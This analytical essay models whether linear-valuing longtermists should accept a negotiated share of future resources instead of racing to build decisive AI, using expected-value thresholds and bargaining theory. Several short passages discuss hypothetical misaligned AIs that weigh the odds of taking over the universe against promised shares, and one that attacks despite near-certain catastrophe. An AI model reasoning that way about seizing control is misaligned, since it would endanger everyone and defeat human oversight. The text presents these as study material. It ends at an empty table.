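# Why risk-neutral longtermists may still prefer AI settlements to racing

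## The choice between a secure share and a race

Longtermists hold that effects on the very long-run future matter most in today's most important decisions. Some of them are also linear valuers, who value twice the resources exactly twice as much at any scale, so a second galaxy is worth as much to them as the first. Suppose several parties are competing to build AI powerful enough to give its owner control of such resources. A linear valuer among them has to choose between competing for everything and accepting a guaranteed part. The usual argument for accepting a part assumes that half is nearly as good as the whole, which isn't true for linear valuers. They might still have reason to accept a part, because the competition could wreck what everyone is competing for.

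A risk-neutral chooser, meaning one who ranks gambles by their expected amount, may prefer a sure payment if gambling could destroy the prize. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a research organisation's proposal for making AI systems cautious about money, contrasts a sure $40 with a gamble that pays $100 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral chooser takes it. If playing also carried a 25% chance of destroying the $100 before the outcome was decided, the average would drop to 0.75 × 0.5 × $100 = $37.50, and the same chooser would take the $40 without having become more risk-averse. Any chance of destruction above 20% would have the same effect.

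### From dollars to galaxies

In the AI version, the gamble is a race in which rivals compete to build decisive AI first and the winner controls future resources. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racers as investing more and more in AI and giving safety concerns lower priority in order to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. "Decisive" AI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination". The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A race could therefore give someone the means to ruin the future well before anyone can control it.

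The alternative to racing is a settlement, an agreement that assigns each party a fraction, s, of total future resources. A party's share is secure if it will in fact get it. The total is very large. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) count 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, the region that a civilisation starting from Earth could still influence.

What corresponds to burning the $100 is existential catastrophe: extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The base case puts its value at zero. Three probabilities then describe the choice:

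- The win probability, p, is a party's chance of winning the race, given that no catastrophe occurs.
- The race risk, r, is the probability of existential catastrophe under a race.
- The settlement risk, c, is the same probability under a settlement, which need not be zero, since people can lose control of AI that they built under a treaty.

Maxipok is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it would compare only r and c, while a linear valuer would also consider p and s.

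A linear valuer needs to know the added risk, a = (r − c)/(1 − c), which is the fraction of survival chances that racing destroys relative to settling. If a settlement carries a 4% risk and a race 28%, racing lowers the chance of survival from 96% to 72%. That is a loss of one quarter, so a = 0.25, as in the gamble with the burning money.

Without that quarter, a linear valuer would need a large share to settle. Forethought gives the example of a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers never intended, that wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral in resources, it will reject any offer of less than half the universe. Forethought contrasts this with an AI whose utility from a wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which flattens quickly as w grows. Even if that AI saw only a 51% chance that humans would honour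 their offer and a 50% chance that a takeover would succeed, a promise of about $394 would keep it cooperative.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's. It allows that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but calls that assumption implausible and argues that deterrence and offers of cooperation can change what the opponent does. The exception is important because a party facing such an opponent has no settlement available, and so no secure share to weigh against its chances of winning.

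### Why abundance persuades some people and not others

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, has argued for years that abundance should make people less grabby. He made this argument in a 2018 talk in London and later set it out in writing in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2024).

Drexler starts with two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so that whatever one gains the other loses. If the stock grows by half and one party goes from an equal share to 90%, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had before, so both still have a strong reason to fight over shares. If the stock instead grows a thousandfold, the party left with 10% is two hundred times richer than it was. Drexler then measures outcomes by the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling counts the same. On that scale, the step from 50% to 90% is small compared with what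 both parties have already gained from growth.

Some arithmetic shows how much of this depends on the logarithm. Suppose each party starts with half the stock, and a party that tries to grab 90% and fails keeps its original holding. How confident of success must a party be to prefer the attempt to an agreed half of the new total?

| Growth in total resources | Logarithmic valuer | Linear valuer |
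|---|---|---|
| By half | 41% | 29% |
| A thousandfold | 92% | 56% |
| A millionfold | 96% | 56% |

As growth increases, the chance of success needed to justify the grab approaches certainty for the logarithmic valuer. For the linear valuer, it rises only until the original holding is negligible, then levels off at 50/90, or about 56%. A linear valuer with a 60% chance of success should therefore attempt the grab whether growth is a thousandfold or a millionfold.

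Drexler says in the talk that he adopts the logarithm "for illustrative purposes", and in the 2024 article he contrasts it with a linear model in which the larger gain matters vastly more. He concedes in a footnote that the logarithm does not fit people very well, since most would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. Real people's returns therefore diminish faster than the logarithm implies, which strengthens his argument for ordinary people but not for linear valuers. The same is true of another factor he lists, that some desires are satiable.

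Both versions also warn that trying to take nearly everything provokes a fight that a fairer proposal would avoid. In the talk, Drexler says that "greed brings risk", and the article names "global destruction" among the possible losses. He returns to the theme in *Coercive Cooperation* (May 2025), where he describes an AI arms race as risky for all sides because so much about it is deeply uncertain.

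The risk of losing everything in a conflict also matters to someone who values resources linearly rather than logarithmically, and who arguably has more to lose. But a linear valuer can't rely on Drexler's conclusion that this risk outweighs the gains from winning. Drexler calls those gains "marginal", which is true only if additional resources have diminishing value. If value is linear, moving from 50% to 90% of the affectable universe is worth eight billion galaxies, so the chance of destruction has to be substantial to outweigh the gain. Neither the talk nor the article gives a figure for that chance.

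### Who values resources linearly

The view that the twenty-billionth galaxy matters as much as the first may seem odd, since nobody values their own consumption that way. It comes from impartial ethics, and in particular from total utilitarianism, under which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. If one galaxy is full of people living good lives, adding a second just like it doubles the sum. The second galaxy adds the same amount whether or not the first exists, a property philosophers call separability.

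The argument for linearity depends on extra resources supporting extra lives. If the population were fixed, people would eventually run out of worthwhile uses for another star. The argument also depends on the universe containing more of the same kinds of resources farther out, which is roughly true at the largest scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill call total utilitarianism a "paradigm linear view" for these reasons, but they describe it as only approximately linear because practical economies or diseconomies of scale could cause some departures from linearity.

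Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish additive from non-additive theories of what makes outcomes better. Additive theories treat the value of a world as the sum of what each being in it contributes. Besides total utilitarianism, they include critical-level views, which count a life as a gain only above some threshold of wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Prioritarianism's diminishing returns apply to wellbeing within a life, so a thousand more lives of the same quality still add a thousand times as much value as one. Tarsney and Thomas class average utilitarianism, among other views, as non-additive.

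Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a longtermist who finds all this excessive usually can't avoid it by putting a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe is as enormous as cosmologists suspect and probably full of other civilisations, then everything humanity could ever do changes the total only slightly. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so the longtermist remains nearly risk-neutral. Forethought's article gives an everyday example of the same effect. An AI with a utility curve ten thousand times gentler than the earlier one is very cautious when the whole universe is at stake, but it is almost indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001, because the smaller gamble covers only a short stretch of the curve.

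Returns really diminish only if the ceiling applies to the difference that humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get near it. Some people hold such views, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find them implausible on several grounds. One is that these views can rank options wrongly even when one option offers at least as good a chance as the other of reaching every level of goodness. Whether or not these objections are decisive, linear valuers are a larger group than strict total utilitarians.

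Risk-neutral longtermists also give no extra weight to certainty, so a settlement's safety won't in itself persuade them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice between a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the long shot is vastly better.

### Three kinds of risk neutrality

"Risk-neutral" can describe a person's attitude to resources, to value, or to probabilities, and people who argue about longtermism and risk do not always mean the same one.

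Someone who is risk-neutral about resources ranks gambles by the expected quantity of resources. This is the sense of "risk-neutral" that matters for the race, and the one this report uses by default from here on. Most people are not risk-neutral about money, because the second $50 does less for them than the first.

Someone who is risk-neutral about value ranks gambles by the expected amount of good they produce, however resources translate into good. A person with Drexler's logarithmic values can therefore be neutral about value while being very cautious about resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future by the gambles one should be willing to exchange for it. A future is worth 0.5, for example, if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. This definition makes neutrality about value true by construction. Neutrality is a substantive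 commitment only if one measures the good independently, for instance by adding up happiness, and then asks whether an even chance of 100 units or none is as good as a certain 50.

The remaining sense of risk aversion concerns the decision rule. Expected utility theory, the standard rule, weights the utility of each outcome only by its probability. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, denies that morality requires this. Suppose that each unit of some good adds the same amount to your utility, and you can have either 30 units for sure or an even chance of 100 units or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 compared with 30, but Pettigrew thinks most people would judge it permissible to take the 30. Diminishing returns can't explain a preference for the 30, because each unit adds the same utility.

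Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility. The rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. An even chance of 100 units, with nothing otherwise, is therefore worth R(½) × 100. If R(x) = x^k, then k = 1 gives ordinary expected utility and a larger k means more caution. Pettigrew's birdwatcher Sheila, who gets equal pleasure from every new species, can reasonably prefer a sure 49 species to an even chance of 100 with a k of only 1.03. At k = 1.5, which Pettigrew calls moderate risk aversion, the gamble is worth about 35 units. Someone this cautious would take Forethought's $40 but turn down the 30 units, since preferring the 30 takes a k of about 1.74.

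A longtermist who rejected expected utility theory could favour a secure share without appealing to catastrophe, but the risk-averse rule that supports this choice can also favour human extinction. Pettigrew models a future with four possibilities. A billion years of bliss has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a billion years of misery has 1 in 10 million, extinction within a century has 1 in 100, and a middling future has the remaining probability. The misery is as bad as the bliss is good. Under expected utility theory, the bliss counts a hundred times as heavily as the misery, so reducing the risk of extinction is a very good use of money. Under the risk-averse rule with an exponent of 1.5, the weight on the bliss shrinks to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight on the misery grows to about 15 in 100 million. The prospect of a long future is then bad on balance. Someone who follows this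 rule ranks a charity working for a peaceful end to humanity above doing nothing, and doing nothing above a charity that prevents extinction.

The ranking stays the same whatever the background probability of extinction, but changes to other assumptions can reverse it. At an exponent of 1.5, it would reverse if art, science and the like made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, or if the miserable future were a tenth as likely as Pettigrew supposes. Reversing it at more cautious exponents would take larger changes. Pettigrew takes no position on what lesson to draw, but expects many readers to take the result as a refutation of the longtermist's ethics.

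Pettigrew also has an argument aimed at people who are not risk-averse. In the example, a climber leads a roped party of eight to a dangerous pitch where a fall would injure everyone. Five of them would go on and three would turn back, but she cannot consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. If that is right, a risk-neutral longtermist deciding on everyone's behalf whether to race may not be entitled to use risk-neutral reasoning.

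A committed utilitarian can reply that other people's attitudes to risk are not part of the sum of wellbeing, and the dispute remains open. But a case for settling that depended on Pettigrew's rule would persuade only people who accept the rule, and they would also have to deal with its implications for extinction. The more demanding test is whether the case for settling holds under the standard rule for a linear valuer with no aversion to risk.

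### People who want more the more they have

Convex valuers, for whom each further unit of resources is worth more than the last, are harder to persuade to settle than linear valuers. Suppose a chooser values money by its square. The $40 is then worth 1,600, and an even chance of $100 is worth 5,000. A 25% chance of burning the money lowers the gamble's value only to 3,750. This chooser would take the $40 only if the risk exceeded 68%, compared with 20% for the risk-neutral chooser.

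The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives the extreme example of an AI whose utility doubles with every extra unit. It owns everything within reach except one house, whose occupant has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The AI attacks despite calculating that it has only about one chance in eighty billion of seizing the house before the bomb goes off. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "ultra-fanatical" because anyone who held them would accept high risks of extinction to start settling space only slightly sooner.

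Even here a deal is possible, as a commenter on the essay points out. The occupant could offer the AI a lottery with a slightly better chance of winning than an attack, on condition that the AI shuts itself down if it loses the lottery. A convex valuer would accept because the lottery improves its chance of getting everything, for which a fixed share is a poor substitute. A linear valuer is indifferent between half of the galaxies for certain and an even chance of them all, so it can bargain over shares like anyone else, provided the share is large enough.

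Diminishing returns make modest shares acceptable to most people, but linear valuers do not have diminishing returns. The risk of catastrophe could make modest shares acceptable to them too, if it lowers their acceptance threshold (the smallest share that a party prefers to racing) far enough.

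## When a linear valuer should accept a share

Let the whole of future resources count as 1, so that a share of 0.4 means 40% of everything. A party that races will end up with either 1 or 0. It gets 1 only if the race ends without a catastrophe, which has probability 1 − r, and if it then turns out to be the winner, which has probability p. Its expected holding is therefore p(1 − r). If it accepts a secure share instead, and the settlement carries no risk of catastrophe, it gets s for certain. Linear valuers care only about which of these amounts is larger, so they should accept when

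s > p(1 − r).

Suppose two evenly matched rivals face a race with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Each has p = 0.5 and r = 0.2, so racing gives each an expected share of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and either should accept any secure share above 40%. A front-runner with p = 0.9 in a race with a 10% risk of catastrophe has an expected share of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and should turn down a secure share of 75%.

The size of the prize does not affect what share a linear valuer should accept. If astronomers found that humanity could reach twice as many galaxies, both sides of the inequality would double and the evenly matched rivals would still want 40%.

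Someone with diminishing returns would accept a much smaller share than a linear valuer. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, and the loser keeps one unit. Both value resources by their logarithm to base 10, so 10,000 units are worth 4 and one unit is worth 0. The gamble is therefore worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and either power would settle for anything above 1% of the total. A linear valuer with the same odds would hold out for half, since the example includes no catastrophe. With a 90% chance of winning, the logarithmic power would want about 40% and the linear one 90%.

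A government can easily misapply the rule by counting the risk of catastrophe twice. The win probability p is conditional on no catastrophe. If the government puts its chance of "coming out of this in control" at 40%, it has probably already allowed for catastrophe, so 40% is its threshold. If it multiplied by 0.8 again, it would get 32% and might accept too small a share.

### When settling is risky too

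A settlement that carries its own risk gives a party s with probability 1 − c and nothing otherwise. The comparison becomes

s(1 − c) > p(1 − r).

Dividing both sides by 1 − c gives s > p × (1 − r)/(1 − c). The fraction is the chance of surviving a race divided by the chance of surviving a settlement. This ratio is the proportion of survival chances that racing leaves intact, or 1 − a, so the acceptance threshold is **p(1 − a)**.

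Suppose a party has a 60% chance of winning a race, and the chance that nobody survives is 20% with a race and 5% with a settlement. Racing is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the party, and each unit of share in a settlement is worth 0.95. The party should therefore accept a share only if it is above 0.48/0.95, or about 50.5%. If the settlement carried no risk, the threshold would be 48%, so the 5% risk is enough to make an offer of 49% unacceptable.

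Linear valuers have no preference for settlements as such. If a settlement were riskier than the race, a would be negative and the threshold would rise above p. This extra risk could arise if, for example, a treaty concentrated all AI development in one badly run project. With a race risk of 10% and a settlement risk of 20%, a party with a 90% chance of winning should refuse even an offer of everything, because racing has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and settling has an expected value of at most 0.80.

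### Why shared risk cancels

Much of the danger from advanced AI may exist whether or not anyone races. Suppose that catastrophe has a 50% probability even under a settlement, because controlling such systems is hard, and that racing cuts the chance of survival by a tenth. The probability of survival is then 0.5 under a settlement and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 under a race, so c = 0.5 and r = 0.55. The threshold is p × 0.45/0.5 = 0.9p, the same as if settling were safe and racing carried a 10% risk. The shared 50% risk halves the value of both winning and a share, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

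A high estimate of AI risk is a reason to settle only if settling lowers that risk. An optimist may therefore have more reason to settle than a pessimist. Suppose the optimist puts the risk at 2% with a race and zero without one, while the pessimist puts it at 60% with a race and 59.5% without. Racing cuts the chance of survival from 100% to 98% by the optimist's estimate, a loss of 2%, and from 40.5% to 40% by the pessimist's, a loss of about 1.2%. The pessimist should demand a slightly larger share, despite thinking that humanity will probably not survive either way.

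The cancellation depends on measuring added risk as a fraction of survival chances. If two people agree instead that racing adds five percentage points, the more pessimistic one does have more reason to settle:

- If the risk rises from 0% to 5%, racing destroys 5% of survival chances.
- If it rises from 50% to 55%, racing destroys 10% of them.
- If it rises from 90% to 95%, racing destroys half of them, and the threshold falls to half the win probability.

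The source of the danger therefore matters. If some difficulty in controlling AI would defeat a patient project as surely as a hurried one, it applies to both options and drops out of the comparison. Danger that comes from hurrying counts against racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models this kind of danger. In its economic model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed.

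### Thresholds for leaders and laggards

The table gives the smallest share a linear valuer should accept, for different chances of winning and different amounts of added risk.

| Win probability (p) | Added risk 1% | Added risk 10% | Added risk 20% | Added risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29.7% | 27% | 24% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 69.3% | 63% | 56% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 89.1% | 81% | 72% | 45% |

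A laggard with a 30% chance of winning should accept an even split however much risk racing adds, and should accept a 30% share if racing adds any risk. It should refuse a 25% share when the added risk is 10%, but accept it when the added risk is 20%.

The smallest share the evenly matched party should accept depends on how much risk racing adds. It should accept 45% if racing cuts the chance of survival by a tenth, but it shouldn't accept 40% unless racing cuts that chance by more than a fifth.

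A party with a 70% chance of winning should prefer an even split once the added risk passes about 29%. With a 90% chance, it should accept half only if the added risk is above 44%. If the added risk is 20%, the party with a 90% chance should still insist on at least 72%, which leaves at most 28% for everyone else.

Leaders nevertheless make the larger concessions. An added risk of 20% lowers the threshold by 18 percentage points for a party with a 90% chance of winning, but by only six for a party with a 30% chance. Both thresholds fall by a fifth, but the leader's falls by more points because the leader expected more from the race.

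By the same rule, a linear valuer should accept s if the added risk of racing exceeds 1 − s/p. Drexler's argument about conflict in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* doesn't give this threshold. Suppose a linear valuer could hold 50% in peace, or fight and be certain of getting 90% if the conflict didn't destroy everything. They should prefer peace only if the chance of destruction is above 44%. Whether an AI race is anywhere near that dangerous is an empirical question.

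Misjudging the odds of winning usually matters more than misjudging the added risk. For the evenly matched party facing a 10% added risk, overestimating its win probability by ten percentage points raises the threshold by nine points, while underestimating the added risk by ten points raises it by only five. For the laggard, the same errors raise the threshold by nine and three points. The two errors matter equally only for the party with a 90% chance of winning. Since each side applies the rule to its own estimates, two overconfident rivals could both reject a settlement that both should accept.

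### A tiny added risk and a tiny share

A linear valuer should not rule out racing merely because it adds a small risk of extinction. Suppose that racing removes one ten-thousandth of the chance of survival and that the party has an even chance of winning. With 20 billion galaxies at stake, the added risk reduces the party's expected holdings by one million galaxies. One percentage point of share is 200 million galaxies, so a party that settles for 49% rather than 50% gives up 200 million galaxies to avoid an expected loss of one million. The smallest share it should accept is 49.995%.

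Vast stakes magnify the value of both the offer and the race, so a tiny added risk from racing changes the decision only when the two are almost equally good. For example, a party with a 50% chance of winning would otherwise be indifferent between racing and a guaranteed 50% share, so any added risk from racing makes the share the better choice.

A linear valuer with a 90% chance of winning the race should refuse an offer of 1% of the affectable universe, unless racing would reduce the chance of survival by at least 98.9% relative to settling. This holds even though 1% is 200 million galaxies, more than any person or state could ever use for its own comfort.

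If racing really were that close to suicide, though, the strong party should accept the 1% share. Its strength matters only insofar as it raises the chance of winning a prize that still exists, so it doesn't entitle the party to any minimum share.

### The guaranteed utopia

Many people will find it hard to accept that the rule favours long shots like the one Moorhouse and MacAskill describe in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In their "Common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people at any time live wonderfully happy lives on an Earth restored to a natural paradise, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. The long shot is to give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction in the near term. According to common-sense intuition, no future could be good enough to justify that gamble.

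Linear valuers should take the gamble if the better future is large enough. The gamble is like a race with r = 0.999 in which the party is certain to win if anyone survives, so the threshold is 0.001. Common-sense utopia is worth accepting only if it has at least a thousandth of the better future's value. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts roughly 10²² accessible star systems, and the utopia occupies only one of them. If every system could support equally good lives, the utopia's share would be about 10⁻²², and the gamble would be worth about ten billion billion times as much as the guarantee.

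The comparison above applies only if the guaranteed utopia will never spread beyond its one solar system. If it might spread, a linear valuer would value it far more than its present population suggests. But a utopia that will never grow is arguably an existential catastrophe, since humanity would permanently lose most of what it could have achieved. A linear valuer therefore sees a choice between certainly losing nearly everything and a 99.9% chance of losing everything.

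One could treat this as a refutation of linear value, accept the gamble, or keep linear values and still decline the gamble. In the notes to *No easy eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a view about which prospects are better need not settle what anyone ought to do. Someone could rank the gamble higher and also hold that it is wrong to take fanatical gambles, or to impose large risks on other people. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it can't apply the acceptance rule mechanically to a race either. A 20% chance of killing everyone is a large risk to impose on other people, and a prohibition that covered it would rule out racing, however small the share offered instead.

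The case is also a weaker guide to realistic settlements than it might seem, because its alarming verdict depends on how little of the universe the utopia uses. If the safe option were 1% of all galaxies instead of a single solar system, it would be ten times as good as the gamble. A linear valuer who prefers the gamble to one solar system should still refuse it when the alternative is a share of the size common in political settlements.

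People who are unsure whether value is linear might try averaging across views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with credence divided equally among three views, one unbounded and two with a ceiling on how good the future can be. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of about 0.53. By that method, an evenly matched racer should settle for a single solar system, because the race is worth only 0.5 even with no risk of catastrophe.

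That would make settlement very easy, but the result comes from giving all three views the same scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this scaling implausible, because the unbounded view's influence would then depend on how big the reachable universe happens to be. Under the methods they find more plausible, the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones, so the linear verdict counts for more and the acceptable share rises again. How far it rises depends on comparisons between moral theories that nobody knows how to make with confidence.

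### Bounded views that act like linear ones

Even if the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, a longtermist will value humanity's contribution nearly linearly if humanity can change the total only slightly. *Beyond Existential Risk* also makes this point. How small must the change be before the acceptance rule applies?

Average utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is the average wellbeing of everyone in it, is a good test case. It isn't linear in population, because adding happy people can never raise the average above their own wellbeing. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this with ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1. Raising all of them to 2 brings the average to 2, but adding new people at 1.5 can't bring it above 1.5, however many are added. An average utilitarian who knows of nobody else will always prefer to help the people who already exist.

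Suppose there is also a background population that neither choice affects, say a million billion lives with an average welfare of zero. Helping the existing people adds ten billion units of welfare. Adding new people contributes 1.5 units each, and the increase in headcount barely changes the average. Adding new people is therefore better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as such a background grows, average utilitarianism converges on critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level at the background's average welfare. Each new life then adds a fixed amount, equal to its welfare minus that average.

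They credit Carl Shulman's 2014 blog post, *population ethics and inaccessible*, with an earlier sketch of the argument. If n new lives are better by w than the average in an existing population of N, adding them raises that average by wn/(n + N). Doubling n nearly doubles the improvement while n is small compared with N, but once n is much larger than N, further lives barely raise the average.

We can use this formula to work out what an average utilitarian should accept. Suppose a party has an even chance of winning and an added risk of 10%, so its linear threshold is 45%. Suppose also that the number of lives it could create is proportional to its resources, and that the other base-case assumptions hold.

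| Background population, compared with what all the resources could support | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| 100 times as large | 44.8% |
| 10 times as large | 42.7% |
| Equal | 29.0% |
| One hundredth as large | 0.8% |

An average utilitarian bargains almost exactly like a linear valuer once the background population is just ten times the size of humanity's possible future. If the background population is only a hundredth the size of that future, they will accept almost any offer.

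Life on Earth is too small to supply the required background. Shulman estimates that past animal life exceeds another fifty years of life as usual by six or seven orders of magnitude, which is enough to make the long-term future very important to an average utilitarian. But past animal life is still tiny compared with a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies. If Earth's past is the only background, humanity could achieve nearly all the possible improvement in the average without leaving the solar system, and an average utilitarian has no reason to risk a race for the rest.

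A bounded view resembles a linear one at the scale of galaxies only if very many beings exist elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas consider it plausible that this background population is orders of magnitude larger than the population of all the space humanity could ever affect. But thinking this likely may not be enough for an average utilitarian to act on it. Shulman observes that, on causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, uncertainty about distant populations leads to acting as if they didn't exist. This is because humanity's choices can change the average enormously if it is alone, but hardly at all if others outnumber it a million to one. Even a 1% credence in being alone can therefore dominate the calculation, and if humanity is alone, a small share is nearly as good as everything.

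Other decision theories tell agents to choose as though they were setting the decision of everyone who reasons as they do. The combined effect of those decisions on the average might be large even in a crowded universe, which would bring back diminishing returns. Shulman suggests an exception if most of the welfare in the universe belongs to creatures that are nowhere near building a civilisation, because almost all of it would then be independent of such choices. Whether bounded views are nearly linear thus depends on cosmology and decision theory, while the linearity of total utilitarianism does not. Near-linearity probably adds some people with a ceiling on value to the group who should use the acceptance rule, but not necessarily all of them.

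### Relaxing the assumptions

The threshold p(1 − a) rests on several simplifications. Under them, a party with a 70% chance of winning and an added risk of 20% has a threshold of 56%.

**The winner takes all.** If the loser of a race instead keeps a tenth of the resources, the favourite gains less by winning and keeps something if it loses, so its threshold drops to 52.8%. A laggard with a 30% chance of winning gains more from the loser's share than it loses from the winner's smaller share, so its threshold rises from 24% to 27.2%. Leaving something for losers therefore brings everyone's demands closer to the middle, which can make the laggard harder to satisfy.

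The threshold rests on the assumption that a rival's future is worth nothing. It falls if the rival would do some good with what it controls, and rises if the rival's future would be worse than nothing. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* models the latter case, counting a loss to an opponent's aligned AI as being as bad as winning is good.

The 56% threshold assumes that catastrophe has zero value, but some catastrophes could be worse than extinction, for example if they filled the future with suffering. If the average catastrophe is as bad as half the universe is good, the party's threshold falls by half of the added risk, to 46%. Shared risk still cancels, because the party faces the same amount of it whether it races or settles. Catastrophes worse than extinction matter especially on bounded views, which, according to *Beyond Existential Risk*, give much more weight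 to losses than to gains even where they are otherwise close to linear.

A risk-neutral party considers only expected amounts, but Pettigrew would allow people to be more cautious. Under the risk-weighted rule with an exponent of 1.5, the threshold becomes [p(1 − a)]^1.5, so it falls from 56% to about 42%. Someone that cautious would accept an even split that a risk-neutral party with the same values should refuse.

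**The share is secure.** A linear valuer with an 80% chance of receiving its promised share, and nothing otherwise, needs a promise of 70% to match a secure 56%. Doubt about delivery can quickly make agreement impossible. In Forethought's takeover example, a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of successfully taking over and a 51% chance of receiving what it was promised would need a promise of 98% of the universe. Forethought doubts that humans could convince an AI that they would hand over even half.

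## When rivals can agree on a split

A settlement needs a split that gives every party at least its acceptance threshold. Suppose all the parties are linear valuers who agree on the added risk, a, and on each party's chance of winning. Somebody wins any race that ends without a catastrophe, so the win probabilities sum to 1. Each threshold is a win probability multiplied by 1 − a, so the thresholds sum to 1 − a. Once every party has its minimum, a fraction a of all future resources remains to divide.

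The bargaining range is the set of splits that every party prefers to the race, and its width equals the added risk, a. Take a leader with a 70% chance of winning, a laggard with a 30% chance, and an added risk of 20%. Their thresholds are 56% and 24% of the resources, which leaves 20% to bargain over. The leader could get anywhere from 56% to 76%, so it would reject an even split. Dividing the spare 20% equally would give the leader 66% and the laggard 34%. Giving each party a share equal to its chance of winning, 70% and 30%, would also work. That rule works for any positive added risk, because each party gets what it would expect from a race that added no danger.

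Two linear valuers can therefore agree exactly when settling is safer than racing. If racing adds no danger, the only split that neither would reject is 70–30, and neither gains by signing. If settling is more dangerous, the minimum shares they would accept add up to more than 100%, so no split satisfies both.

The thresholds of linear valuers in one race add up to 1 − a, no matter how many rivals there are. But if one of them stays out of the deal and keeps the others rushing, the deal removes less risk and leaves less to share.

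If the parties disagree about the added risk, the width of the range is the average of their estimates, weighted by each party's probability of winning. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning. If the leader puts the added risk at 5% and the laggard puts it at 40%, the width is 15.5%. If they swap estimates, it is 29.5%. Warning the leader about the dangers of racing therefore does more good than warning the laggard.

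### Why costly conflict leaves room for a bargain

The general version of this result comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight, since both sides lose something by fighting and would do better to agree beforehand on the outcome the war would have produced. In Fearon's example, two sides can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so a risk-neutral side should accept any split that gives it more than $30. In whole dollars, any split that gives each side $31 to $69 is better for both than fighting.

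More generally, suppose one state wins with probability p, and war does damage worth f₁ to it and f₂ to its opponent, measured as fractions of the prize. Both prefer peace whenever the first state's share lies between p − f₁ and p + f₂, a range of width f₁ + f₂. This holds even if both sides are risk-neutral, and Fearon notes that risk aversion widens the range. The result fails for convex valuers, who like gambling with what they have. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, though Hitler may have been one.

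The formula fits an AI race if the race's danger is counted as a cost. In the 70–30 example, racing reduces the leader's 70% by a fifth, or 14% of everything, and the laggard's 30% by a fifth, or 6%. The range for the leader's share is still 70 − 14 = 56% to 70 + 6 = 76%.

Ordinary wars bring many other losses that widen the range, such as money, soldiers and cities. Fearon measures these losses relative to the value of the prize, so they matter less when more is at stake. They hardly matter to a linear valuer with 20 billion galaxies at stake. A race that bankrupted both sides but left the galaxies within reach would create almost no room for a deal. Only a loss that grows with the prize can create much room, and the obvious one is the chance of losing the prize altogether.

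### The same bargain between logarithmic valuers

Forethought's model of a US–China split, with 10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser, leaves out catastrophe, so its room for agreement has to come from somewhere else. If the United States has probability p of winning, racing is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. For China the equivalent is 10^(4(1−p)) units. Forethought defines the surplus as what remains after both have received these amounts:

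10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

At even odds each power needs 100 units, so 9,800 units, or 98% of the total, are surplus.

Two powers that value resources linearly would have no surplus in the same position. The United States expects p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 1 units from racing, and China expects (1 − p) × 10,000 + p × 1. These always sum to 10,001, one unit more than a deal can divide, because in this model the loser of a race keeps one unit on top of the winner's 10,000. The whole 98% therefore comes from the two powers' dislike of gambling with resources.

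| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus, logarithmic, no catastrophe | Surplus, linear, no catastrophe | Surplus, linear, added risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
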